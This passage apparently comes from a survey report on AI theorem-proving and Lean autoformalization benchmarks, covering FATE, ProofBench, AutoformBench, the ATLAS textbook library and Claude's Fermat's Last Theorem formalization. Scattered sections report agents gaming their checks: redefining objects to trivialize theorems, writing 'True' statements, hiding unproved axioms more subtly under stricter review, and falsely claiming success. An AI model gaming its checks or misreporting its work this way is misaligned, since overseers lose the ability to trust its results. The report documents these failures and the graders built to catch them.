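Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, wrote separate questions for each ability. They collected 321 undergraduate and graduate problems from 13 fields, and 298 of them have Lean statements. One problem concerns a random walk that moves up one step with probability p and down one step otherwise, and asks for a proof of a formula for the average time until it reaches either of two limits. In the short-answer version, the model has to find the formula. In the multiple-choice version, it has to pick the most useful theorem from five options. (The answer is the optional stopping theorem.)

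| Model | Multiple choice | Short answer | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.9% | 64.2% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.0% | 66.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.7% | 58.0% | 10.9% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 21.2% | 4.9% | 10.6% |

GPT-5.4 and the specialized Goedel-Prover-SFT both scored 10.6% in Lean, but when asked to pick the right theorem from five options, GPT-5.4 usually succeeded and Goedel-Prover-SFT did about as well as guessing. Training on Lean may have left Goedel-Prover-SFT bad at answering ordinary questions, so its low multiple-choice scores don't prove that it knows no mathematics. They do show that models with very different abilities can get the same score in Lean. The best Lean score was 21.9%, by the newer Goedel-Prover-V2.

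The three columns are not perfectly comparable. Recognizing a theorem is easier than using it, and a model can reach a correct answer by faulty reasoning. The questions also cover different subsets of the problems. The short-answer percentages are consistent with a set of only 81 problems, and the Lean percentages with a total of 320, which is more than the number of problems with Lean statements. If Yuan and colleagues counted the problems without Lean statements as failures, GPT-5.4's Lean score should be 11.4%, which would barely change the gap.

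For 30 of the problems, experts wrote a second version that looked different but relied on the same mathematics. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved six originals whose reworded versions it failed, and never the reverse. The corresponding counts were two and one for GPT-5.4, and four and two for several provers. Differences that small could easily be chance. Some reworded problems may also be slightly harder. In one, the original describes a triangle as the set of all weighted averages of three points, and the new version calls it the smallest convex set containing them, so a prover has to connect the two descriptions. The results suggest some models depend on familiar wording, but 30 problems are too few to measure how much.

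Yuan and colleagues also turned the correct multiple-choice answers into hints and added them to the Lean prompts. DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-R1 then proved more theorems, whereas two Goedel provers proved far fewer. Yuan and colleagues suggest that general models can use advice in words, while specialized provers rely on formal proof patterns learned in training, which the advice disrupts. Both Goedel provers scored close to chance on the multiple-choice questions used for the hints, which fits this explanation. But any unfamiliar text in the prompt might have had the same effect. Adding an irrelevant hint of the same length would test this.

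The gains for the DeepSeek models are evidence that they had trouble with the mathematics as well as with Lean. A hint such as "use the optional stopping theorem" contains mathematics but no Lean, and it would help little if the model had already thought of the theorem. DeepSeek-R1 had picked the wrong theorem almost half the time.

### How quickly the scores rose

The FATE results were out of date within months. By February 2026, the simple agent in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) had proved 66% of FATE-H and 24% of FATE-X. That same month, *M2F* (2026) reported automatic proofs for 96% of FATE-H. In October, *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90% on FATE-X, the highest published score on that benchmark.

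The M2F system did not solve four of the FATE-H problems on its own. It solved one of these with some expert help and left two open. The fourth had an incorrect formal statement, so the failure was not the system's. Moalla and colleagues found several such errors in a collection of research conjectures. For example, their system disproved the Lean version of the Poincaré conjecture, which was missing a hypothesis.

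The h1 system lets a model edit a Lean file, see the errors after each change, search Mathlib and keep going until the proof is accepted or the money runs out. In one experiment, only the software around the model, Claude Opus 4.8, changed. The model solved 63 FATE-X problems in Claude Code, a general coding agent, 73 in Claude Code with h1's instructions and Lean tools, and 83 in h1 itself. Its training was the same in all three cases, so at least 20 of its failures in Claude Code were not caused by mathematics too hard for the model.

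Scores on another graduate-level test have also risen. *FormalProofBench* contains 200 problems from textbooks and qualifying exams in fields such as analysis, probability and algebra. The model receives each problem in words and in Lean, and has up to 40 turns to search Mathlib, run code and submit a proof. In March 2026, the best score was 33.5%, by Claude Opus 4.5. By October 29, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and AlephProver, a specialized system, had proved all 100 problems in the private set of the live version, Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026). Four other models had scored 99%. Sonnet 5.5 averaged less than six minutes and $0.56 per problem.

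Vals AI warns that scores on the current version are not comparable with earlier scores, so the rise from 33.5% to 100% does not measure progress exactly. The test does not supply written proofs, so the models still had to find the arguments themselves.

Low scores on ProofBench can have causes unrelated to mathematics or Lean. DeepSeek V4 scored 16% because it usually ran out of turns before submitting a proof, and nearly every proof it did submit was correct. AlephProver repeatedly failed one problem in algebraic geometry under a spending limit of $75, then solved it for $113 when Vals AI raised the limit.

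Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show how much testing conditions matter. It scored 5% on the doctoral problems of MA-ProofBench without Lean, 26% on ProofBench with 40 turns, and 81% on FATE-X in h1, at an average cost of $113 per problem. The conditions don't explain the whole range because the problems differ, but all three sets include problems at the level of doctoral exams.

### Do the models lack only the language?

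Jiang and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was translating a proof into Lean, not the mathematics. The best support for this view comes from FATE-H, where DeepSeek-R1's written proofs were about as good as those of trained algebraists, its Lean code followed those proofs, and nearly all of its failed attempts contained invented names or mistakes about Lean. The experiment with Claude Opus 4.8 also supports this view, because better access to Lean raised the score without any new training in mathematics.

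The best evidence that models also fail at the mathematics comes from the harder problems. DeepSeek-R1's written proofs failed on 67 of the 100 FATE-X problems, so even a perfect translator would have left most of them unsolved on a single attempt. The specialized provers' written proofs failed on more than 90. Models may also have seen written proofs of many textbook problems during training, in which case a correct proof can come from memory.

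Access to Lean can improve the mathematics too. On one FATE-X problem, DeepSeek-R1 counted the elements of a group but left out those whose order is a composite number. It corrected its natural-language argument only after trying to write the formula in Lean. Some of the recent gains may therefore come from better reasoning, and newer models are also better at mathematics. Yuan and colleagues found that models used Lean's error messages mainly to fix small mistakes in the code. After that, the models often got stuck on claims they could not prove or applied the wrong theorem.

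There is also no sharp line between mathematical ability and skill in Lean. The agents in *AutoformBench* had a written proof of every theorem, but their success still depended less on the field of mathematics than on whether they could build the missing definitions and lemmas. Choosing a good definition takes mathematical judgment as well as knowledge of Lean.

The claim that models lack only the language is roughly right for DeepSeek-R1 on FATE-H, but wrong for the same model on FATE-X.

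### What this means for MathAtlas

None of these proof scores can substitute for a MathAtlas score. A model that scores 100% on ProofBench has proved statements that experts wrote, but it may still make mistakes when it writes the statements itself. It is also possible that a model might translate a theorem's statement correctly even if it fails to prove the theorem.

The experts also did much of the work that MathAtlas requires of the model. FormalProofBench included only problems that people could state and prove with Mathlib as it was. Yuan and colleagues set aside 23 problems because of gaps in Mathlib. In FATE-X, 38% of the problems needed concepts that Mathlib lacked, such as Gorenstein rings. Specialists defined these concepts in advance, writing an average of 2.4 definitions for each of these problems. *LeanCat* (2025), a benchmark in category theory, found that giving an agent the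 formal statement as well as the problem in words made a decisive difference on abstract problems.

Other researchers have used the FATE problems for statement formalization, the task in MathAtlas. For *MathForm* (2026), two experts judged one translation of each problem by each of four models. The best model got 42% of FATE-H right. Goedel 32B got 27%, compared with 68% on the easier undergraduate set, FATE-M. On FATE-X, the method with the highest compile rate in *Decompose, Structure, and Repair* (2026) produced code that compiled for 31% of the statements. The systems that have proved most of FATE-H and FATE-X are much stronger than these formalizers, so their higher success rates don't show that writing the statements is harder than proving them.

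Goedel 32B scores 27% on FATE-H but only 7.3% on MathAtlas. Both sets contain graduate-level material, but the FATE problems are self-contained and come from algebra, which Mathlib covers well. This suggests that missing context and definitions cause many of the failures on MathAtlas, although the two benchmarks also use different graders and cover different ranges of fields.

To test this directly, a model could restate each MathAtlas entity in ordinary language, with every hypothesis and type spelled out, before writing any Lean. If experts accepted the restatement but the Lean version was wrong, the model's difficulty would be with Lean rather than the mathematics. The ReForm 8B statements that compiled would be a good place to start, since the judge rejected about half of them.

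## What changes when a stronger model can run Lean and try again

Patel and colleagues gave each model one attempt per item and never showed it Lean's output. People who write Lean usually compile every few lines, read the errors and fix them. An agent is a model set up to do the same, and newer models working as agents have proved hundreds of advanced theorems. It is less clear whether these agents would also do well on MathAtlas, because it asks for statements and definitions, not proofs.

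### The loop, step by step

One of the AutoformBench tasks comes from *Learning with Submodular Functions* by Francis Bach. Its proof needs the simple fact that, for any list of real numbers, the sum of the absolute values equals the ordinary sum minus twice the sum of the negative numbers. For 3, −1 and −2, the sum is 0 and the negative numbers add up to −3, so the formula gives 0 − 2 × (−3) = 6, which is 3 + 1 + 2.

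An agent might reach this fact as follows. It drafts a proof that cites a Mathlib theorem under a plausible name and compiles the file. Lean reports that it doesn't recognize the name. The agent searches Mathlib and, let us say, finds nothing in the form it needs, but it does find theorems about absolute values and about the smaller of two numbers. So it adds the missing lemma itself, for a single number x:

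```lean
theorem abs_split (x : ℝ) : |x| = x - 2 * min x 0 := by
  rcases le_total 0 x with h | h
  · rw [abs_of_nonneg h, min_eq_right h]; ring
  · rw [abs_of_nonpos h, min_eq_left h]; ring
```

The second line splits the proof into two cases. If x is at least zero, the smaller of x and 0 is 0, and both sides equal x. If x is at most zero, the smaller is x, and both sides equal −x. The instruction `ring` finishes the algebra. Once Lean accepts the lemma, the agent applies it to every number in the list, compiles again and moves on to the next error.

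The final formula in the book is missing two factors of ½, which the AutoformBench experts added when they wrote the Lean statement. An accepted proof of the corrected formula uses the fact about sums as a helper lemma.

On tasks with a single proof to fill in, GPT-5.6 Sol's successful runs took a median of 102 turns, where a turn is one response from the model plus the tool calls it makes.

### AutoformBench

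Researchers at Meta and several other institutions released AutoformBench in November 2026. They chose theorems that are missing from Mathlib but close enough to its contents for an agent to make progress. Of the 341 tasks, 230 have one proof to fill in and 111 have several, up to 59. The agent can read and edit files, run short pieces of Lean code, compile the whole project and search Mathlib with a tool called Loogle. It has no internet access and can spend at most $200 per task.

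According to Cabannes, many leading models tend to cheat, for example by redefining a key object so that the theorem becomes trivial. The grading program therefore copies only the agent's solution into a fresh workspace and checks that the statement and the experts' definitions are unchanged and that the proof uses no forbidden axioms. A second kernel, written independently of Lean's own, then checks the proof again. The grader contradicted only 10 of the agents' 2,969 reports of success or failure, and all 10 were false claims of success.

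Agents also tended to give up early. If one reported failure before using a tenth of its budget, the software normally prompted it to keep working. The last column of the table shows how many tasks each model would have solved if its run had ended the first time it reported failure.

| Model | Tasks solved | Share of 341 | Solved before any surrender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 82% | 269 |
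| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 62% | 211 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 59% | 184 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 53% | 181 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 53% | 141 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 52% | 138 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 48% | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 45% | 146 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 44% | 150 |

Anthropic released Opus 4.8 two weeks after MathAtlas appeared, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. The best score among these models rose from 44% to 82% in a little over three months of releases.

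All nine models solved the same 129 tasks, and 59 tasks remained unsolved. GPT-6 Astra solved 66 that no other model solved and missed only one that another model solved. The unsolved tasks include 15 of the 27 on elliptic curves and 10 of the 28 on Lie groups and algebras, but none of the 25 on high-dimensional statistics.

These tasks are much harder than those in ProofBench, where Opus 5 scored 99% at an average cost of $1.79 per problem, according to Vals AI. The 3,069 runs on AutoformBench cost about $126,000, or $41 each. Only 42 of the 1,369 failed runs used up their budget. In the rest, the model stopped before reaching the limit.

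### One answer without tools

Cabannes also reports a test without the loop, in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash had one attempt at each of the 230 tasks with a single proof and could not use tools. Both models received the complete formal context and the textbook's proof for each task.

| Model | As an agent | One answer, no tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 163 of 230 (70.9%) | 6 of 230 (2.6%) |
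| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 148 of 230 (64.3%) | 3 of 230 (1.3%) |

The nine tasks the models solved in one answer were easy, and all nine models had solved them as agents. The models' training and settings were the same in both conditions, so a 2.6% score on a single attempt is a very poor measure of what a model can do with access to Lean.

The length of the proofs helps explain the collapse. GPT-6 Astra's accepted solutions to single-proof tasks had a median of about 270 lines, not counting unused code. An invented name or mismatched type on any line makes the whole answer fail.

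The agent in this comparison gets more computation, more attempts and more information all at once. A second experiment separates their effects better by removing tools one at a time on a fixed set of 72 tasks, while still letting the model work over many turns.

| Tools | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All tools, three runs | 43, 44, 43 | 38, 36, 38 |
| No Loogle search | 44 | 35 |
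| Can't run short pieces of code | 45 | 36 |
| Can't compile the project | 39 | 24 |
| Can't run Lean at all | 4 | 1 |
| Files only | 1 | 1 |

Without Loogle, the agents searched by reading through files, so the experiment shows only that they can do without this particular search tool. The two ways of running Lean also partly replace each other, and the scores collapsed only when both were removed. When GPT-5.6 Sol could no longer compile the project directly, it found a way to do so through the tool for short pieces of code on 26 of the 72 tasks.

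Starting over, by contrast, helped very little. Across three complete runs, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 45 different tasks and Gemini solved 39, each only one more than in its best single run. Extra attempts seem to help far more when the model can see why the last one failed.

### How much the agents had to build

In GPT-6 Astra's 281 successful solutions, 94% of the code that the proofs relied on was in supporting lemmas and definitions rather than in the proof of the theorem itself. Of these solutions, 92.9% used extra lemmas and 73.3% introduced new definitions. The median solution used 20 lemmas and 3 definitions that the agent had written, and the longest solution ran to 2,640 lines.

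Cabannes ran Opus 5 in both the benchmark's standard agent software and Claude Code. One task was to prove Bézout's theorem, which is about how many points two curves have in common. In the standard software, Opus 5 searched Mathlib 55 times and added 442 lines, but stopped with the central algebra unfinished. In Claude Code, it searched 38 times and kept going until it had completed the proof, adding 1,740 lines. Across all 341 tasks the difference was small, 218 solved compared with 211.

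Access to the textbook made no clear overall difference. Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the book's proof and 200 without it, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 and 133. These comparisons used runs at lower reasoning effort, so the totals are below the main scores. The agents read the book in more than 93% of the runs where they had it, and it sometimes affected the result. Opus 5 proved Rouché's theorem, which compares the number of zeros of two complex functions, only when it could follow the book's argument. On another task, it succeeded only without the book, because the book led it to a method that lost an essential condition.

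Cabannes attributes the small effect to how much mathematics the models already know. Many of the sources are also public lecture notes, which the models may have seen in training.

### Do the gains carry over to statements?

AutoformBench gives the agent expert-written definitions and other declarations of the kind that MathAtlas requires a model to write itself. In the tasks that GPT-6 Astra solved, the theorem depended on a median of five of these declarations, 22 lines in all. Nobody tested whether the agents could have written them.

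Lean's feedback also helps an agent more directly with proofs than with statements. Lean checks whether a proof is correct, but an agent can edit a statement until the errors stop and still not have a faithful translation of the original.

Zhang and colleagues measured this difference with GPT-5.2 on their 227 university-level statements. They gave the model up to three kinds of help: feedback from Lean, search, and drafts by the specialized model Herald. They accepted an output if it compiled and two judge models each scored it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. On a random sample of another system's outputs, this rule agreed with the majority of human reviewers 91.5% of the time.

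| Help available to GPT-5.2 | Compiled | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None, one answer | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| Search | 48.0% | 35.2% |
| Lean feedback | 89.4% | 55.9% |
| Lean feedback and search | 83.3% | 58.1% |
| All three | 87.2% | 57.7% |

Feedback alone nearly tripled the share of accepted statements. It also increased, from 9 to 76, the number of statements that compiled but that the judges rejected. Human reviewers checked all 67 such outputs from the agent with all three kinds of help and confirmed that 54 were wrong, so almost a quarter of that agent's translations were valid Lean with the wrong meaning.

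In one published run, the agent was formalizing a statement from a complex analysis textbook about a polynomial that is not constant. It compiled a draft, then looked up `Polynomial.IsConstant`, `Polynomial.eval`, `Polynomial.isConstant` and `Polynomial.natDegree`. In its next draft it expressed "not constant" as "the degree is not 0", which is a sound repair, and compiled the file again. But a run stops as soon as Lean accepts the file, and the agent can skip checking the meaning even though its instructions include that step.

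With feedback available, the judges accepted 82.9% of statements that took one or two steps and 11.5% of those that took 19 or more. Harder statements take longer, so the extra steps may not be the cause of the lower acceptance rate. Still, a translator could treat a long run as a sign that someone should check the result.

The *Lean-GAP* results for GPT-5 follow the same pattern. When GPT-5 ran in Codex, where it could see Lean's errors and retry, the share of exercises with compiling code rose from 44.1% to 95.5%, but the share of files rated faithful rose only from 45.1% to 51.2%. The small rise in faithfulness understates the benefit, because the judge also rated files that didn't compile. If compiling and being faithful were unrelated, the share of files that were both would have risen from about 20% to 49%. Feedback did not remove the problem of missing concepts. Of the 60 exercises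 on which every system failed, 39 came from the more advanced chapters, where Mathlib has more gaps.

### What stronger models do on statements

Using a better model can improve the formalization of statements more than feedback does. With GPT-5.2 as the only judge, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 83.3% on Zhang and colleagues' statements in one attempt, while GPT-5.2 scored 20.7% in one attempt and 59.0% with all its tools. Zhang and colleagues did not test the newer models with tools.

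A statement may be only a few lines long, and a strong model can often write those correctly without help. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer model than GPT-5.2, could complete hardly any AutoformBench proofs in one attempt.

An earlier, rougher comparison comes from the GitHub user igorrivin (2026). *Polya-Szego Lean 4 Formalization Benchmark* tested how well seven general-purpose models translated problems from a 1925 collection by Pólya and Szegő. Each model saw the problem and the book's solution, and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the seven, graded the results. On 222 problems with readable text, GPT-5.4 scored 38.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 37.8%, Opus 4.6 26.1% and DeepSeek R1 9.5%.

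Those scores are too low because they count missing answers as failures. GPT-5.4 returned no answer for 122 problems, mostly or entirely because of technical faults, and 85 of the 100 answers it did return were correct. The problem-by-problem results cover only 123 problems, so it seems no model answered the other 99. Without those 99, GPT-5.4 scores 69%, Gemini 68%, Opus 4.6 47% and DeepSeek R1 17%. These figures could still be too high, because igorrivin doesn't report checking that the statements compile.

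All seven models failed on one problem, even though its mathematics is standard. A sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 is equidistributed if the share of its first n terms that fall in any interval approaches the interval's length. Many of the models computed this share by dividing one natural number by another. Lean rounds such a quotient down, so 3 out of 10 becomes 0, and the computed share is 0 unless every term falls in the interval. Lean permits this kind of division, so it would not have reported the mistake as an error.

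The strongest evidence against optimism comes from research papers. *FormalTCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 143 theorems from papers accepted at leading theoretical computer science conferences in 2025 and 2026. Opus 5, working in Claude Code with eight attempts at each theorem, produced an accepted statement for 11.2% of them. When experts supplied the statement, it proved 28.7% of the theorems. Wang and colleagues conclude that writing the statement is the bottleneck.

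Their grading makes that conclusion less certain. They used BEq+, the equivalence test that recognized 48.3% of correct translations of undergraduate exercises. If it recognized the same share here, the true figure would be about 23%. It probably recognized fewer, because these theorems need new definitions, and BEq+ would have to prove that the agent's definitions match the experts'. The 11.2% is best read as a minimum, and it doesn't show whether the statements or the proofs were harder for Opus 5.

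Judge models avoid that problem but have trouble when the meaning is spread across many definitions. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 197 examples from 18 Lean projects. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 82.7% of the time, compared with the 56% it would have scored by calling every example wrong.

One example concerns a random process. In the source, the next step averages zero given what has happened so far. An early Lean version also assumed that each step was known before it happened. A step that is known in advance and averages zero must be zero, so the theorem applied only to processes that never move. The mistake was in the condition about what is known at each time, and a reader who saw only the main theorem could easily have missed it.

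### What this suggests for MathAtlas

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published MathAtlas score for an agent or for any of these newer models, so the effect of feedback can only be guessed from the other experiments. If an agent raised ReForm 8B's compile rate on statements from 19.0% to the 87.2% that GPT-5.2 reached with all its tools, and the judge still accepted 48.4% of the compiling statements, 42% of all statements would be correct. But when better prompts raised gpt-oss-120b's compile rate on the full MathAtlas benchmark, only about one in seven of the additional compiling statements was correct. At that rate, about 19% of all statements would be correct.

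Both figures assume that MathAtlas statements are as easy to compile as Zhang and colleagues' statements, which is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues told the agent not to invent definitions, but many MathAtlas items can't be stated without new ones. AutoformBench shows that agents can write such definitions while working toward a proof, where a bad definition tends to cause problems later. The MathAtlas task ends with the statement, so a bad definition would cause no further errors for the agent to notice.

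Access to the book could also help an agent, independently of running Lean. For Example 5.1.14, the agent could open Example 5.1.11 and find the missing equations. The textbook's small effect in AutoformBench isn't evidence against this, because the experts' Lean statements there already fully specified each theorem.

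## Books and research papers formalized in 2026, and what the results establish

On May 28, 2026, fifteen days after MathAtlas came out, Rammal, Patel and colleagues released *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*. The paper describes a system of AI agents that turned 26 textbooks into more than 45,000 Lean declarations, such as definitions, theorems and lemmas. They concluded that formalizing the core of graduate-level mathematics was now technically and economically feasible.

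Both findings can be true because the conditions were different. Unlike the models in MathAtlas, the agents at Meta worked on each book for about a week, compiled their code as they went and built on each other's definitions. They also had to prove the theorems, not just state them.

Meta calls the library ATLAS. It is separate from MathAtlas and from ATLAS 8B, one of the models that Patel and colleagues tested.

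### From one textbook to 26

The Meta researchers had started with a single book, Grinberg's graduate textbook on algebraic combinatorics, which is more than 500 pages long (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026, *Automatic Textbook Formalization*). The book was suitable because Mathlib had the prerequisites but little of the content, and because it gives complete proofs.

Some agents wrote a chapter's definitions and theorem statements in Lean, with `sorry` in place of each proof. Others filled in the proofs. Reviewer agents then checked each change, once for faithfulness to the book and once for code quality. After a week, the agents had completed all 340 target definitions and theorems, in about 130,000 lines of Lean. The run used about 30,000 Claude Opus 4.5 agents and cost around $100,000, or $300 per target. Gloeckle and colleagues estimate that a team of human experts would have cost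 at least as much.

AutoformBot, the system behind ATLAS, does more planning and checking. A script first lists the statements in the book that the agents should formalize. An orchestrator agent then reads the book and arranges the tasks in a graph, so that work on a theorem starts only when the definitions it uses are ready. Each worker agent takes one task, edits its own copy of the project, runs Lean, searches Mathlib and submits the result to a reviewer, which compares it with the book. When a task fails, another agent studies the attempt and writes a guide for the next worker, including the code that almost worked. After each accepted change, a supervisor regrades the affected statements and creates repair tasks for any that fail.

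Rammal and colleagues tested these parts on a small book with 39 targets. With the same budget, the full system completed 77% of them, compared with 57% without the guides and 51% without the supervisor. In a separate comparison of models, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 92% of the targets and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 46%.

Across all 26 books, the agents completed 2,855 of 4,007 targets, or 71.3%, but the results varied widely from book to book. The last column of the table gives the lines of code per completed target.

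| Book | Targets completed | Lines of Lean | Lines per completed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Analysis | 175 of 177 (98.9%) | 2,224 | 13 |
| Number Theory I | 460 of 576 (79.9%) | 54,760 | 119 |
| Algebraic Geometry I | 112 of 186 (60.2%) | 27,393 | 245 |
| Geometry of Manifolds | 40 of 72 (55.6%) | 16,408 | 410 |
| Lie Groups | 74 of 185 (40.0%) | 50,594 | 684 |

Mathlib already contains most of a first course in real analysis, so the agents often did little more than restate Mathlib's theorems. For Lie groups, they had to build much of the theory themselves and completed fewer than half of the targets. Lie theory is also one of the main subjects in MA-Hard.

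The 71.3% figure uses a lenient definition of completion. A theorem counts as complete if its own proof has no unjustified gap, even when it uses another target whose proof still contains `sorry`. But Rammal and colleagues stopped work on each book once further successes became very expensive, so a larger budget might have raised the figure.

The cost is reported only in tokens, about 183 billion, weighted by price so that each unit costs as much as one ordinary input token. At $5 per million, for example, the total would be about $916,000, or $320 per completed target, close to the cost in the first project.

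### How well the library matches the books

Three judge models scored each target from 0 to 5, one for faithfulness, one for proof integrity and one for code quality. A target needed at least 3 from each to pass. The judges could also trace which unproved claims a theorem relied on.

They needed this information because the workers often cheated. AutoformBot's instructions warn against code like this:

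```lean
theorem bezout_theorem : True := by trivial
```

One result is named Bézout's theorem, but its statement is just `True`. Workers also hid unproved axioms deep in the code, or replaced a difficult object such as a manifold with something much simpler, so every later theorem about manifolds was about the wrong object. When Rammal and colleagues made the reviewing stricter, workers hid the axioms more subtly.

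Mathematicians with Lean expertise reviewed the formalization of one book, Stanley's *Topics in Algebraic Combinatorics*, and found most of it solid. The agents had also corrected an error in the book, which claims that certain numbers of absolute value 1 must be roots of unity (numbers with some positive power equal to 1). The number (3 + 4i)/5 is a counterexample, and the agents added the missing hypothesis. But the last two results depended on unproved axioms, and the reviewers concluded that the hardest statements were not faithful to the book. The judges had passed 37 of the book's 39 targets, so their total was consistent with the experts' view.

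Other Lean users were much more critical, including several quoted in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026). Jack McCarthy examined a book for which Meta had reported 56% of the statements as complete, and could not find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry code and thought the agents had succeeded only on results already in Mathlib.

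Neither the review nor these comments used a random sample. The reviewed book had one of the highest completion rates, 95%, while the critics looked at books with rates of 56% and 60%. This pattern suggests that the judges' approval is less reliable in fields where the agents had to write the basic definitions. Nobody has published an error rate based on expert review for the whole library. In slides from June, Meta (2026) listed work with Lean experts on faithfulness among its next steps.

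### Fermat's Last Theorem

On September 4, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long and relies on a large body of earlier work.

The successful run lasted 11 days, from August 7 to 17. Dozens of agents, using an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, produced around six billion tokens of output and wrote about 13 million lines of Lean. They proved 29,511 intermediate theorems before proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Their proof follows Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's argument. Buzzard pointed out in the Xena blog post *FLT* that this was the last theorem left to formalize on a well-known list of 100 formalization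 challenges.

Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together well. Anthropic then switched to Prove2Me, built by members of Columbia University's DAPLab and their colleagues (DAPLab, 2026). Prove2Me keeps every theorem statement in a shared graph, where agents can see what still needs a proof and what they can reuse. Before working on a statement, agents usually had other agents check that it was true, which caught several false statements.

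Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, shows that the agents' planning could be unreliable. On the fourth day, one agent realized that a lemma expected to take a few days depended on a theorem by Ribet that was expected to take months. On the morning of the fifth day, the plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of the proof of a theorem by Mazur, and the agents finished it that evening.

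Humans contributed only the statement of the theorem and occasional comments about priorities, such as a request to finish Mazur's theorem soon. The agents built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects, one of them Buzzard's.

Checking the statement was easy. Written out in full, it looks like this, with `sorry` in place of the 13 million lines:

```lean
theorem fermat (n a b c : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n)
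    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by
  sorry
```

A program confirmed that Claude's statement of Fermat's Last Theorem matched Mathlib's, and the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. The proof involves modular curves and other advanced objects, but the statement mentions none of them, so the proof would still be valid if an agent had defined one of them in a nonstandard way. But in a textbook library, the definitions are part of the result, so someone has to check each of them.

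The achievement is strong evidence that agents can complete very long proofs, but weaker evidence that they translate statements faithfully. Asher compared the intermediate theorems with the literature and found that they often covered special cases or rearranged the material. Anthropic also acknowledges that the agents proved the deep theorems only in the cases they needed.

Lean itself also has bugs. A few days after the announcement, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) revealed one that made Lean appear to accept a very short, invalid proof of the theorem. The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Anthropic had checked Claude's proof with two external programs as well as Lean, which reduces the risk that a similar bug affected the proof.

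Smaller projects no longer need extensive resources. Anthropic researchers formalized Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes) in three days using three personal Claude subscriptions.

### Research papers in about two days

Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at the CNRS and Sorbonne University in Paris, spent part of September 2026 formalizing research with collaborators. Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, lists the results, including these:

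| Work formalized | Time | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| The Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem on fluid flow | about 48 hours | 414,000 |
| Two other theorems on fluid flow | about 48 hours | 208,000 |
| Armstrong and Vicol's 145-page paper on diffusion | about 36 hours | 270,000 |
| A paper on fluid flow by Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol | 1–2 days | 87,000 |

The list also has three more of Armstrong's own papers, one of which took more than a million lines.

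Armstrong uses ordinary $200 subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT. He puts the source papers in a folder and asks one strong model to act as orchestrator. If there are several published proofs, another model identifies the easiest to formalize, and a third writes a detailed outline. The orchestrator breaks the proof into a graph of statements. It has the statements of the main theorems and key lemmas written in Lean, then freezes them so the agents can't make their work easier by changing a claim. Up to 12 cheaper models write the proofs, and stronger ones fix their mistakes. Armstrong estimates that the cheapest model gets about 80% of its work right.

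The diffusion paper needed about 1,900 lines of Lean per page, compared with 260 for Grinberg's textbook. A likely reason is that Gloeckle and colleagues picked a book whose prerequisites were already in Mathlib, while a research paper relies on many results that aren't.

These results look very different from those on FormalTCS, where Opus 5 produced an accepted statement for only 11.2% of theorems from recent papers. Part of the gap comes from that test's strict grading. But Armstrong's agents also had days to work on a single paper, and he knows the subject well enough to pick suitable sources. He had written several of the papers himself, which made it easier for him to notice a wrong statement.

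### When the Lean proof differs from the written one

One paper on Armstrong's list studies a result that OpenAI announced in September 2026 about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI found a smooth flow, driven by a smooth outside force, that breaks down after a finite time. It published a written proof and a Lean formalization.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean proof establishes the theorem, but they object that it does not show the written proof is correct.

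People use "autoformalization" for two different tasks. In one, the system receives a correct Lean statement and a written proof, and succeeds if it finds any proof that Lean accepts. In the other, it must translate the whole text faithfully, including the arguments. A system that succeeds at the first task may not have translated the written proof faithfully, because it can depart from the text whenever that helps.

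Their simplest example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while the original expression is 1. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model silently used the correct factors instead. A proof along those lines could look like this:

```lean
theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
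    0 ≤ x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 := by
  have h : x ^ 3 - x ^ 2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) ^ 2 * (x + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg _) (by linarith)
```

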